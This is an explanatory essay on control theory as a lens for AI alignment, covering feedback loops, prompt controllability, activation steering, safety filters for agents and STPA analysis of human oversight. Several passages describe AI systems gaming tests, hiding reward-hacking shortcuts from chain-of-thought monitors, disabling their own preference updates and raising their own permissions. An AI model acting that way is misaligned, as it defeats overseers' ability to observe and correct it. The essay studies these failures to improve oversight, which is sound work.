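# Control theory as a frame for AI alignment, and its critics

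## Feedback control and how alignment is described in its terms

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system near a target by measuring and correcting it. Feedback devices existed before the theory. Cornelis Drebbel regulated the furnace of an egg incubator in about 1620, and James Watt adapted a spinning-ball speed governor to the steam engine around 1788. The theory began with the astronomer George Airy, who found that the governor turning his telescope could send it into wild motion and analysed why, as Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* recounts. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell published what was apparently the first systematic study of when such devices are stable.

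AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them. Some alignment researchers borrow the engineers' vocabulary for it. They treat training as a correction, human oversight as a feedback loop, and AI and society as two systems that act on each other. (AI safety researchers also use the phrase "AI control" for protocols that contain a model they do not trust, which is a different subject.)

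### The loop

A room with a thermostat has all the parts of a feedback control system. The room is the *plant*, the system being controlled. The temperature on the dial is the *set point*, the thermometer is the *sensor*, and the *error* is the set point minus the reading. The *controller* turns the error into a command for the *actuator*, a heat pump that can warm or cool the room. Cold weather and open doors are *disturbances*. The controller doesn't have to forecast them, because it reacts to their effect on the temperature.

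The alternative, which engineers call open-loop control, is a plan fixed in advance, such as a timer that runs the heating for two hours whatever the weather. Pearson's chapter illustrates the difference with a car in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. If the controller sets the throttle for 65 mph on the flat and never reads the speedometer, the car slows to 60 mph on that hill. If the controller instead reads the speedometer and applies ten degrees of throttle for each mph of error, the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. However, even on level ground the car now settles about 0.6 mph below 65, because some error has to remain to hold the throttle open.

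That calculation ignores time, and time is where feedback gets dangerous. Let the heat pump act once every ten minutes, each time changing the room's temperature by *K* times the error. *K* is the *gain*, which measures how strongly the loop responds. If a constant disturbance adds *d* to the error at every step, then

e(t+1) = (1 − K)·e(t) + d

With *d* = 0, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*, so the error shrinks toward zero whenever *K* is between 0 and 2. In that range the loop is *stable*, meaning that disturbances fade or stay bounded instead of growing. If a room is 5 degrees too cold and *K* = 1.2, the next error is −1 (1 degree too warm), then 0.2, then −0.04, each a fifth the size of the one before.

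If the weather also cools the room by 0.6 degrees a step, the error settles at *d/K*, which is half a degree. It stays there for the same reason the car stayed below 65, because with no error the controller would add no heat to offset the cold. The standard fix is an integral term, which adds further heat in proportion to a running sum of past errors. If this term doesn't make the loop unstable, the error settles at zero, because the sum keeps changing as long as any error remains.

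Then suppose the thermometer reading arrives one step late. The equation (with *d* = 0 again) becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t−1)

If a room has been 5 degrees too cold, *K* stays at 1.2, and only the age of the reading changes, the errors run 5, −1, −7, −5.8, 2.6, 9.6, 6.4, −5.0, −12.8. The heat pump keeps warming the room when it is already hot and cooling it when it is already cold. The swings grow by about 9.5% a step because, at this gain, the oscillation scales by the square root of *K* each time, and √1.2 is about 1.095.

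One step of delay cuts the stable range of *K* from 0–2 to 0–1. Lowering *K* to 0.5 would steady the room's temperature, but the lasting error from the cold weather would rise from 0.5 to 1.2 degrees. Pearson's chapter calls this the design trade-off. Engineers want the gain high enough to suppress errors but low enough to avoid instability, such as the squeal of a public-address system.

Three more terms recur in the alignment literature. *Robustness* means that the loop still works when the engineer's model of the plant is somewhat wrong or the plant changes. *Controllability* means that the available inputs can bring the plant to the desired outputs from any starting state. *Observability* means that the sensor readings over time are enough to work out the plant's internal state.

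### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied this reasoning to machines that learn. His example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand anything such a machine does, but he worried that they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished.

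Wiener pointed out that human intervention is itself a feedback action. A working off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient cannot stand because the muscles, though sound, no longer provide feedback on the position of the limbs. In the terms above, the actuator works and the sensor has failed. He also gave the plainer example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. As with the late thermometer, the feedback is delayed. Wiener attributed the problem to two operators working on different time scales, and he thought it would arise whichever of them was faster.

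Wiener's best-known sentence depends on this point about speed. It warns that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. An owner can survive a badly chosen production target by checking the warehouse every morning, but not by checking it twice a year. The slower the feedback loop, the better the original instruction has to be. Wiener's darkest example was a machine trained on war games whose scoring rules differ from what the country wants. Such a machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

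Arthur Samuel, who used the game of checkers in his research on machine learning, disagreed in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears a machine with ambitions of its own, but it does little to answer the bottle factory example, in which the machine ruins its owner by following the owner's instruction exactly.

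### Two modern statements

The parts of the loop have counterparts in present-day AI. Interpretability tools are methods for reading what happens inside a model, and activations are the internal signals that pass through it while it runs.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The AI model |
| Set point | Temperature on the dial | The behaviour people want |
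| Sensor | Thermometer | Evaluations, monitoring, interpretability tools |
| Error | Dial minus reading | Gap between the behaviour people want and what the sensors report |
| Actuator | Heat pump | Training, prompts, edits to activations, a pause |
| Disturbance | Cold weather, open doors | New situations, changes in what people want |

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave an informal version of the argument in 2019, using the example of a car programmed to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. With perfect knowledge of the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, a programmer could in principle compute each turn of the wheel beforehand. In practice, small errors would compound until the car left the road. A car with sensors only has to detect that it is drifting and steer back. Control theory supports this intuition, since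 for many motion tasks engineers can prove that a feedback controller will reach its goal safely even if an adversary pushes it, as long as the size of the push is limited. There is typically some push that would make a plan without sensors fail.

Shah criticizes the hope of learning human values once and for all, as a complete formula that ranks every possible future. Shah compares that formula to a plan for driving a car that is computed in advance, and compares the wind on the car to changes in what people want as their circumstances and technologies change. Any alignment proposal therefore needs some way to take in new information about what people want in situations very different from today's. Shah does not require a person to correct the system every few seconds, since the information could arrive in less obvious ways. Beren Millidge has since made a related case for feedback while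 AI systems help build their successors.

In the obvious design for such a loop, an AI system keeps a running estimate of what people want, updates it from their feedback, and always chooses the action that scores best on the current estimate. Shah points out that disabling the updates may itself score very well, because future updates would change the estimate and lead the system to choose actions that score worse by the current one. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because the room it regulates has no goals that disconnecting the thermometer could serve.

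In *Out of Control* (2025), Elija Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, not just a source of analogies. Perrier objects that too many of the field's results are observations about particular models, which makes them hard to generalise or compare. Perrier also argues that researchers have no shared account of where each method acts on an AI system or how methods interfere with one another.

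Perrier answers the second complaint with an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers. From bottom to top, they are physical infrastructure, system software, the AI framework (the programming tools for building models), model architecture, the training process, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, interactions among many agents, and societal impact. Each layer has its own measurements and means of correction, ranging from voltage sensors and error-correcting memory in chips to audits and legislation at the top. The layers also affect one another. Badly chosen training data can defeat a good filter on the model's outputs, and correcting a societal harm may require changes several layers down, in the data or the architecture. The stack is a useful checklist, but it does not predict anything by itself, so the strength of the proposal depends on the mathematics.

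Perrier illustrates the mathematics with a toy model that joins the training layer to the behaviour layer. The state is *w*, the list of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step applies an update *u*, and the model's safety score *y* is a weighted sum of the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here *c* is a known list of numbers that sets how much each weight counts towards the score, and both noise terms are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve). The task is to minimise a total penalty for *y*'s distance from a target, large weights and large updates. Engineers solved this class of problem decades ago. A Kalman filter estimates the weights by combining the model's predictions with the noisy scores, and a linear rule turns the estimate into an update. A theorem called the separation principle lets engineers design the filter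 and the rule independently and still minimise the expected penalty. Perrier wants guarantees of this kind for alignment.

This result depends heavily on the toy model's assumptions, though. In a real network, the score depends nonlinearly on the weights and also depends on the prompt, so a linear version can hold at best for small changes around one particular set of weights. The toy model also treats the weights as hidden and *c* as known, whereas a developer can read every weight but has no such list as *c*.

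The model's equations also limit what the filter can detect. A single score makes only one direction of change in the weights observable, even if there are a billion weights. With two weights and *c* = (1, 0), for example, only the first affects the score, so the second can drift anywhere without changing a reading. Training noise keeps pushing the weights in the unobservable directions, so the filter's uncertainty grows without limit. The equation Perrier gives for the filter's steady setting has no solution when the noise reaches every weight, because a matrix of rank one would have to equal a matrix of full rank. Adding more scores helps, but each one makes at most one more direction observable.

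Gaussian noise also leaves out systematic error, such as the error produced by an AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Averaging over enough readings removes Gaussian noise, which has no pattern, but will not remove this kind of error. Perrier offers the toy model only as an illustration, and argues that control theory also has tools for uncertain and nonlinear systems. The toy model is not evidence for that larger claim. Better evidence comes from researchers who have tried control methods on working language models.

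### The set point nobody knows

Shah himself notes a limit of the driving analogy. The driver knows the destination is Los Angeles and only has to stay on the road, but in alignment people do not fully know what they want, so their feedback may be wrong even when they are attentive and honest. Shah concludes that the process by which people work out what they want also needs care, including protection from manipulation.

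Control can be possible even when the set point is unknown. Pearson's chapter notes that some thermostats now learn a household's preferred temperature from its habits. But that is an easy case, because the occupants can feel at once that they are cold and turn the dial. With a question such as how many of its decisions a society should hand over to machines, people may not be able to tell that they chose wrongly until much later.

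In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the mistake back to AI research's "standard model", in which the designer supplies a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that control theory does the same when it minimises a given cost function. Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. In control terms, the machine must estimate the set point as well. This uncertainty also bears on the flaw Shah found in the obvious design. Under suitable assumptions, a machine that is unsure of a person's preferences does at least as well, by its own estimate, if it lets that person switch it off, because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks.

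Russell acknowledges a gap in his proposal. Preferences change with experience, and a machine could gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. In control terms, a loop can bring its error to zero by changing the set point instead of the plant, and the error signal looks the same either way.

A separate problem would remain even if people knew exactly what they wanted. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. For example, in a story from Pearson's chapter, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, and a supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

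Better control cannot correct a biased sensor, as the heating equations show. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, an integral term will bring the *reading* exactly to the set point and leave the room 2 degrees too cold, however well the engineer tunes the loop. In alignment the bias is unlikely to stay constant. Training towards a safety score favours whatever raises the score, which can include changes that work like the cold tap. Stronger training may then widen the gap between the score and the safety it is meant to measure.

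Perrier gives two replies to this objection. The first is that it applies to every method based on optimisation, not just control theory. That is true, but it does not solve the problem. The second is that control theory has tools for bad conditions: minimax methods, which prepare for the worst case, robust versions of controllers that replan as they go, and game theory for dealing with an opponent. These tools do protect a loop against an inaccurate model of the plant or a hostile disturbance, but in their usual form they take the objective as given. A controller can therefore keep a toxicity score below its limit in the worst case without answering the objection, which is about the score itself.

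An engineer could strengthen the reply by listing several candidate objectives and choosing the action whose worst result across the list is least bad. This gives some protection against picking the wrong objective, as long as the list includes what people want and is not so broad that every action looks terrible under some objective. Somebody still has to write the list, and the method doesn't protect concerns that nobody thought to include.

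## Steering language models and keeping agents within safe limits

An engineer working with an unfamiliar system wants to know whether the available inputs can bring it to the desired output, whether feedback can hold it there, and whether anything can rule out failure on the way. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models, mostly small ones, on all three questions.

### What prompts can reach

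The *reachable set* from a given starting state contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce in a given number of steps. The *controllable set* contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting state. For a chatbot, the starting state is the conversation so far and the inputs are the user's next messages. If some message can make the model write a formal letter after a polite opening, but no message can after a joke, then formal letters are reachable from the polite opening but are not in the controllable set.

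Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, gave early definitions of both ideas for language models and tested models including Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched by computer for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the model continue with a chosen token (a word or piece of a word). Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a four-token prompt made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

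That sounds like a great deal of control, but it concerns one token at a time and prompts that an optimiser found. People usually want a whole text of a certain kind, and they ask for it in ordinary words. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a project from Apple and two universities, measured how well this works. Their method treats the model as a black box. It sorts the possible outputs into *N* bins, draws inputs at random, and ignores any bin that a random input hits with probability below *p*. A bin with probability *p* or more escapes *m* independent samples with probability at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to take

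m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

With ten bins and δ = p = 0.05, that comes to 104 samples. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside. To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues repeat the sampling from many starting states and keep the bins reached from all of them. They relax the definition slightly, counting an output as controllable if at least 90% of starting states can reach it.

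In the main experiment, the user requests a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scores the result. After each attempt, the user tells the model the requested and achieved scores, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (weights) became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The outputs also overshot the target despite the feedback, and the black-box method can't show why.

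Full controllability means only that every level of formality can result from some request, so a request for 0.3 could still produce 0.6. Larger Qwen models were more controllable, but without examples the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on another. With examples, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of the requested range of average word lengths and Qwen3-4B only 7%, yet Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number and Gemma3-4B was not.

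Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, measure and starting states. For safety, the choice of inputs matters most. A developer who samples thousands of ordinary requests and never sees a harmful output has learned that ordinary requests rarely produce one. An unusual prompt may still produce one, and Bhargava and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen tokens can greatly change a model's output.

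### Feedback across a model's layers

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these activations pass through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. To reduce toxicity, researchers run the model on toxic and harmless prompts and average the activations at each layer for each set. Subtracting the toxic average from the harmless one gives a direction, and adding some of it to the activations while the model runs tends to make the output less toxic.

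Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, treat the layers as steps in time. The harmless average is the set point and the difference *r(k)* at layer *k* is the error. Their method, PID Steering, adds this correction at layer *k*:

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The letters in PID stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Suppose that along one direction the errors at the first three layers are 4, 3 and 2.5, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, the proportional term contributes 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The integral term adds 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 for the errors at the two earlier layers. The derivative term subtracts 0.05 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.025 because the error is shrinking. The total correction is 3.175.

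Nguyen and colleagues show that several older steering methods use only the proportional term, so they leave a lasting error, as the heater does in cold weather. The integral term can remove this error but tends to overshoot, and the derivative term limits the overshoot.

The integral term cannot cancel some disturbances. Here the disturbance comes from differences among prompts, since a correction computed for the average prompt doesn't suit each one exactly. The correction enters before a layer and has to pass through it, so if the layer cannot produce a change in some direction, no correction can offset a disturbance in that direction. Some error also remains while the disturbance, or the layers' response to steering, keeps changing from one layer to the next. The guarantee applies to the error's long-run value, and a real model has only a limited number of layers in which to reach it.

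The toxicity experiment used 1,000 prompts chosen to test for toxic continuations. A classifier measured the toxicity of the outputs, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, measured any loss of general ability.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic outputs | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic outputs | Llama3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 51.8 | 1.21% ± 0.41 | 64.2 |
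| PID Steering | 0.51% ± 0.21 | 51.3 | 0.72% ± 0.49 | 64.5 |

PID Steering cut toxicity about eightfold and lowered MMLU scores by 1.8 points in one model and 0.8 in the other. But Mean-AcT, the best rival, is a proportional controller by Nguyen and colleagues' own analysis, and it achieved about 95% of that reduction on Gemma and 90% on Llama. The spreads of the two methods overlap, so the evidence that the integral and derivative terms help here is weak. The absolute level of toxicity also depends on how it is measured. A language model used as the judge in place of the classifier rated 2.90% of Gemma's outputs and 4.36% of Llama's as toxic under PID Steering.

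A bigger problem with calling this feedback is that developers compute every correction in advance, because the errors *r(k)* are differences between averages over the training prompts. The model gets the same vectors for every new prompt, whether or not it is drifting towards toxicity. There is a loop of sorts during design, because the calculation at each layer accounts for the steering at earlier layers, but at run time the method is closer to a well-designed heating timer than to a thermostat. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) makes the same criticism, calling the result effectively open-loop.

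Skifstad and colleagues use feedback to steer a language model as it runs. At each layer, their controller measures how strongly the current activation points in the chosen direction, subtracts that from a target, and scales the correction by the difference. They choose the gains beforehand, using a linear approximation of each layer to predict how a correction at one layer will affect later ones. They report better results than earlier steering methods on toxicity and truthfulness. The method closes the loop around a direction inside the model, so whether the text is harmless still depends on how well that direction tracks harm.

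### States with no way out

Steering lowers the rate of bad outputs. To rule out failure, an engineer needs to know which states can still avoid it, and *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a standard way to find out. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, set out the usual form. Let *h(s)* be the safety margin in state *s*, negative if the system has failed, and let *f(s,a)* be the state that follows action *a*. The value *V(s)* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

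V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

Take a car approaching a wall, with four possible states.

| State | Margin h | Possible next states | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 2 | Too fast to stop, or parked | 2 |
| Too fast to stop | 1 | Crashed, whatever the driver does | −1 |
| Crashed | −1 | Crashed | −1 |
| Parked | 3 | Parked | 3 |

The crashed and parked states never change, so their values equal their margins. A car going too fast to stop has a margin of 1 because it hasn't hit anything yet, but every action leads to the crash, so its value is min{1, −1} = −1. The cruising car's better option is to park, which gives it a value of min{2, 3} = 2. The safe set consists of the states whose value is at least zero, here cruising and parked. A *safety filter* is a program that lets a controller act freely as long as its next action keeps the system in the safe set, and substitutes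 a safe action otherwise. In this example, the filter has to step in while the car is still cruising, and one that checked only for collisions would step in too late.

Computing *V* exactly is hard for large systems, so engineers often look for simpler certificates. A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity that falls as the system runs, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding one proves that the system settles. A *control barrier function* measures the margin between the system and the edge of the safe region, and some available input can always keep that margin from shrinking too fast near the edge. In the definition in the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), the permitted rate of decline depends on the margin. If the limit is half the margin per second, a margin of 4 may fall by 2 per second, a margin of 1 by 0.5, and a margin of zero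 not at all. The filter then picks the permitted input closest to the one the controller proposed.

A barrier of this kind lets the system get arbitrarily close to the boundary. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine it with a Lyapunov argument to keep generated text at least a set distance from a toxicity threshold. They prove that the margin holds if generation starts far enough inside the boundary and the model and toxicity classifier meet certain conditions. So far they have shown the improvement in simulations on a small transformer.

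### Filters for agents

AI agents take actions as well as producing text, so the usual safeguard of refusing to continue can itself be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that declines to steer a car already heading for an obstacle. The paper's filter, ReGuard, combines a monitor and a recovery policy in one language model with 1 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to approximate *V* from text descriptions of the situation, and it proposes a safer action when the value falls too low.

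In a simulated driving task, ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison policy with access to the simulator's true state reached it safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same task with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. In a shopping task, where the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o matched that result without special training.

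Pandya and colleagues also trained a more conventional guardrail, which checked only whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing it with a capable recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the guardrail triggered when the car was already going too fast to stop.

These results support planning ahead, but they fall well short of ruling out failure. The formula guarantees safety for the exact *V*, but ReGuard uses a learned approximation, which was too optimistic. The monitor flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy then failed to keep the car safe.

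Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, bound an agent's risk by having engineers reduce its situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. Logs of past runs provide estimates of how likely each tool call is to change those facts, with a margin of error. The risk calculation assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous action the filter permits, and that the true probabilities are the most dangerous ones within the margin of error. If the resulting risk exceeds a chosen limit, the procedure forbids more actions until the risk is within the limit.

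The certificate therefore covers any agent whose actions pass through the filter. Because the bound does not depend on the model's behaviour, a developer can swap in a new model without recalculating it, and it still holds if the model behaves differently in testing than in deployment.

Baheri and Wei checked the bound on a small grid whose true probabilities they knew. The filter certified a risk of at most 7.2% within 16 steps, and the exact worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified bound every time. But the filter was so cautious that it forbade about half of all combinations of state and action on the grid.

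In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built their filter from the logs of 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter that gave hazards missing from the logs a probability of zero certified zero risk and let an adversarial agent cause harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter, which treats an untried action as maximally uncertain, blocked the harm while forbidding only 4.2% of combinations. They also ran 1,050 episodes with a scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models, each at two settings. The share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% without the filter and was zero with it.

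The filter even increased the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model tended to raise its own permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call and the system prompted the model again, it got the confirmation.

### What the certificates assume

One objection is that all these guarantees apply only to a model of the system and a chosen measure of harm. For example, an agent that never deletes a protected file can still write a false report.

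Pandya and colleagues argue that developers should define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overdrawn account, rather than by the wording of the output. This is an improvement where outcomes are easy to measure, but it requires a simulator that reports them reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that many fields lack one. Their filter also handles only one fixed definition of safety. Tabbara and colleagues are working on that limit with a robot filter that takes its safety rule in plain language. In simulated tasks, it reduced violations and worked to some extent on rules that were not used in training.

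Baheri and Wei treat errors in the model of the system more quantitatively. Their main assumption is that the yes-or-no facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent's earlier history can still shift the probabilities of what happens next by a total of η, the certified risk over *T* steps rises by at most Tη/2. They also test the assumption on the logs. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected the omission.

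However, the allowance can exceed the whole risk budget. In the file system, with *T* = 10, the largest shift Baheri and Wei measured was 0.08, which is less than shuffled data produces by chance and so gives no sign of a problem. But a developer who wanted to tolerate a shift of that size would have to add as much as 0.4 to a risk budget of 0.05. Keeping the addition within the budget would require η to be 0.01 or less. The logs cannot establish that, because the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one".

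The method also assumes that the agent can always stop safely, which is true of most file operations but not of Pandya and colleagues' moving car. It further assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it. This is true of a file system but might not be true of a manager who approves an agent's requests. A manager who trusts one model may approve its requests more readily than another's, and the probabilities in the old logs would then be wrong.

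## Human oversight and society as feedback loops

A manager who approves an AI agent's requests is part of a control loop, and so is a developer who decides whether to release a model. These people often work with late or partial information, and measuring a model can change what they see. Once a model is in use, the loop also includes its users, whose behaviour supplies data for the next model.

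### Sensing, deciding and intervening

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as making the sun rise. Control in this sense depends on what people can achieve, whether or not they can command a particular machine. If a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer decide cases, it has lost control, even though no AI system has gained any.

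Achieving a goal takes a loop with three functions: sensing the state of the world, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. Monitoring AI agents has this form. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and trigger automated safeguards or human review. The monitor does the sensing, a reviewer may decide what to do, and cutting off the agent's access is one way to intervene.

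Each function can fail. Chin and colleagues write that sensors can be biased, too coarse or too slow, or can stop working altogether. A safety team that sees only monthly averages, for example, could miss a serious fault that affected a few users on one day. Decisions can fail through paralysis, rigid rules or corrupted information. Interventions can come at the wrong time or in the wrong place, as when a company withdraws a model from its own app but leaves it running in other companies' products.

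A loop can also work as designed and still serve the wrong goal. Reviewers who are judged by how many cases they close have a reason to approve requests quickly, whatever their company's safety policy. Chin and colleagues therefore add other conditions for control: people must be able to revise their goals, the goals of each part must fit those of the whole, and the system must have enough capacity to handle disturbances.

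*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes two weaknesses of human overseers. Highly autonomous systems often act faster than people can react, and people tend to trust automated decisions even when the evidence contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. Slowing the AI system down would give overseers more time to react but would do less to correct misplaced trust, and it would make the system somewhat less useful.

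Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 requests are harmful, and that an attentive reviewer rejects 90 of them. After months of routine approvals, the same reviewer rejects only 30. Harmful approvals have risen from 10 to 70, but because rejections have fallen from 90 to 30, a manager could easily think the agent has become safer.

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and who recommend "attunement" to how the system already works. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't provide the engineers' guarantees. Chin and colleagues leave "reliably" to be defined case by case, and without a model of how a society responds,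 nobody can calculate a safe gain for a policy.

### Accidents as control failures

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a way to analyse such loops without equations. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, which can happen even when no component fails. For example, an evaluation can correctly find a dangerous ability and the staff can follow every procedure, but an accident can still happen if the warning goes to someone with no authority to stop the release.

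System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this model into a four-step method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who controls what, and with what feedback), look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, does harm, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. A developer's decision to pause a model's release could go wrong in any of these four ways.

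| Unsafe control action | Example with a release pause | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The developer releases a model after a test has found a dangerous ability | The result never reached the person who could stop the release |
| Harmful | The pause holds back a safer model, so users stay on one with a known flaw | The developer assessed only the new model's risks |
| Mistimed | The pause comes after customers have downloaded the model | Testing took longer than the release schedule allowed |
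| Wrong duration | The developer lifts the pause before the repair works | One passed test counted as proof of the repair |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the action, the type (how the action is unsafe), the context, and the resulting hazard. In one example, the developer (controller) fails to order (type) a pause (action) after a test finds a dangerous ability (context), so the public gets a model without adequate safeguards (hazard). Analysts then look for causes, such as missing feedback, a mistaken picture of the situation, or a bad decision rule. They turn each cause into a requirement, for instance that testers report directly to someone who can stop the release.

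According to the 2025 STAMP/STPA paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be particularly hard to overcome because of the mismatch in speed between people and machines that Wiener described.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI (the most capable models). One hazard it identifies is that safeguards may be too weak for the model they are meant to contain. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall short, a second constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

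The first constraint is demanding because it refers to "actual" capabilities, while a developer can compare safeguards only with the capabilities that tests have revealed. A model that can do more than its tests show will therefore violate the constraint without anyone noticing. STPA is good at exposing this kind of dependence on testing before an accident, but it does not estimate how likely the failure is, and its list of scenarios is only as complete as the analysts' understanding of the system.

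### When training reaches the sensor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

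Over the run, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), features of the solutions associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working well.

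This was one small run, and it did not yield a production model. But in a comparable Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the decline.

Alignment researcher Abram Demski's 2019 distinction between selection and control helps to explain what happened. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, can try many candidates, score them and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts on the one situation it is in and can't go back to try another.

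Suppose a builder who wants a room at 20 degrees inspects 1,000 unheated rooms and keeps every one whose thermometer reads 20. Ten of the rooms are at 20 degrees, and 40 colder ones have thermometers stuck at 20. Stuck thermometers were in 4% of the original rooms but are in 80% of the rooms the builder keeps. A thermostat in a single room can also have a faulty thermometer, but using it to control the temperature doesn't make a fault more likely.

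Reinforcement learning selects among many attempts by making the high-scoring kinds more likely. For example, an honest attempt might earn 0.5 points on average, because it often fails, while a shortcut earns 1. A 0.7-point penalty for mentioning the shortcut would cut its score to 0.3, below that of honest work, but a shortcut the model doesn't mention would still earn 1. Training can therefore favour not mentioning the shortcut without the model planning to deceive anyone.

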